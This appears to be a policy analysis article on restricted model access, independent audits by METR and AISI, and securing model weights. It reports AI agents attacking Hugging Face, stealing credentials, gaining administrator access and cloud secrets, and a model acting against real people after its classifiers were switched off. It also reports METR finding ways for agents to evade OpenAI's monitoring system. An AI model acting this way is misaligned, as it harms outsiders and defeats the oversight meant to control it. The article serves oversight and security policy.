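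That seems too dismissive of what METR found, but right about what is missing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

American and British officials tested a different part of the system when they attacked Fable 5's safeguards to measure how hard they were to break. This outside check is much better than a developer's promise, but it doesn't measure how often paying customers get past the safeguards unnoticed. To measure that, a tester would need access to a sample of customers' records, and customers would reasonably want limits on who could read them.

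METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a better example of an outsider checking a developer's conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment (the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In a separate test that month, METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents.

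More access makes outside tests more reliable, since a tester with little time and information may miss a real danger or exaggerate a small one. But every added tester also gives outsiders another possible way in, as when they used the login of a contractor's employee to reach Mythos Preview. Auditors therefore need the same account security and isolation as customers in the highest access tier. RUSI's proposal for shared, published rules on access would also help, if the rules covered what auditors may see and how they must protect it.

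### Why each approach needs the other

Restricted access creates records that an auditor can use. On July 20, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their records and worked out that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. If criminals had made the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face would have had only its own records, and METR's investigators could not have read the agents' reasoning to find out why they did it.

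Restricted access also depends on isolation. OpenAI's research model had no customers, which restricts access at least as much as any identity check could, but it still attacked strangers. Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5 from criminals, but it let AISI, about as trustworthy a user as it could have chosen, switch off the safety classifiers. Because AISI had left the internet connection open, the model spent three days acting against real people.

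The worst failure of this kind would be the theft of a model's weights, because the thief could then use the model without vetting, classifiers or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five levels of protection, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They expected protecting weights against those states to take years of further investment.

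There is little public evidence on where the leading developers now stand on that scale. OpenAI's own test agents, without human help, got administrator access to a research cluster and reached secrets the company stored in the cloud. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI keeps its most valuable weights somewhere safer, because METR's terms excluded the extent of the compromise. But a foreign intelligence service would have had the same kind of tools, plus spies and money, and this part of the network probably wouldn't have stopped it.

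Limiting outgoing traffic gives a developer's security staff much longer to notice the theft of a large model. A 1.5-terabyte model takes 25 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second, but more than 17 days at one megabyte a second. OpenAI's new network controls include a check for unusual volumes of data. An employee could still carry the model out on a drive, so the developer also has to limit who has access to it.

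After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and stopped running the model. This made the weights harder to steal, but it also prevented METR from questioning the model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Unless OpenAI restores access, nobody can put the model in a better sandbox to see whether it escapes again.
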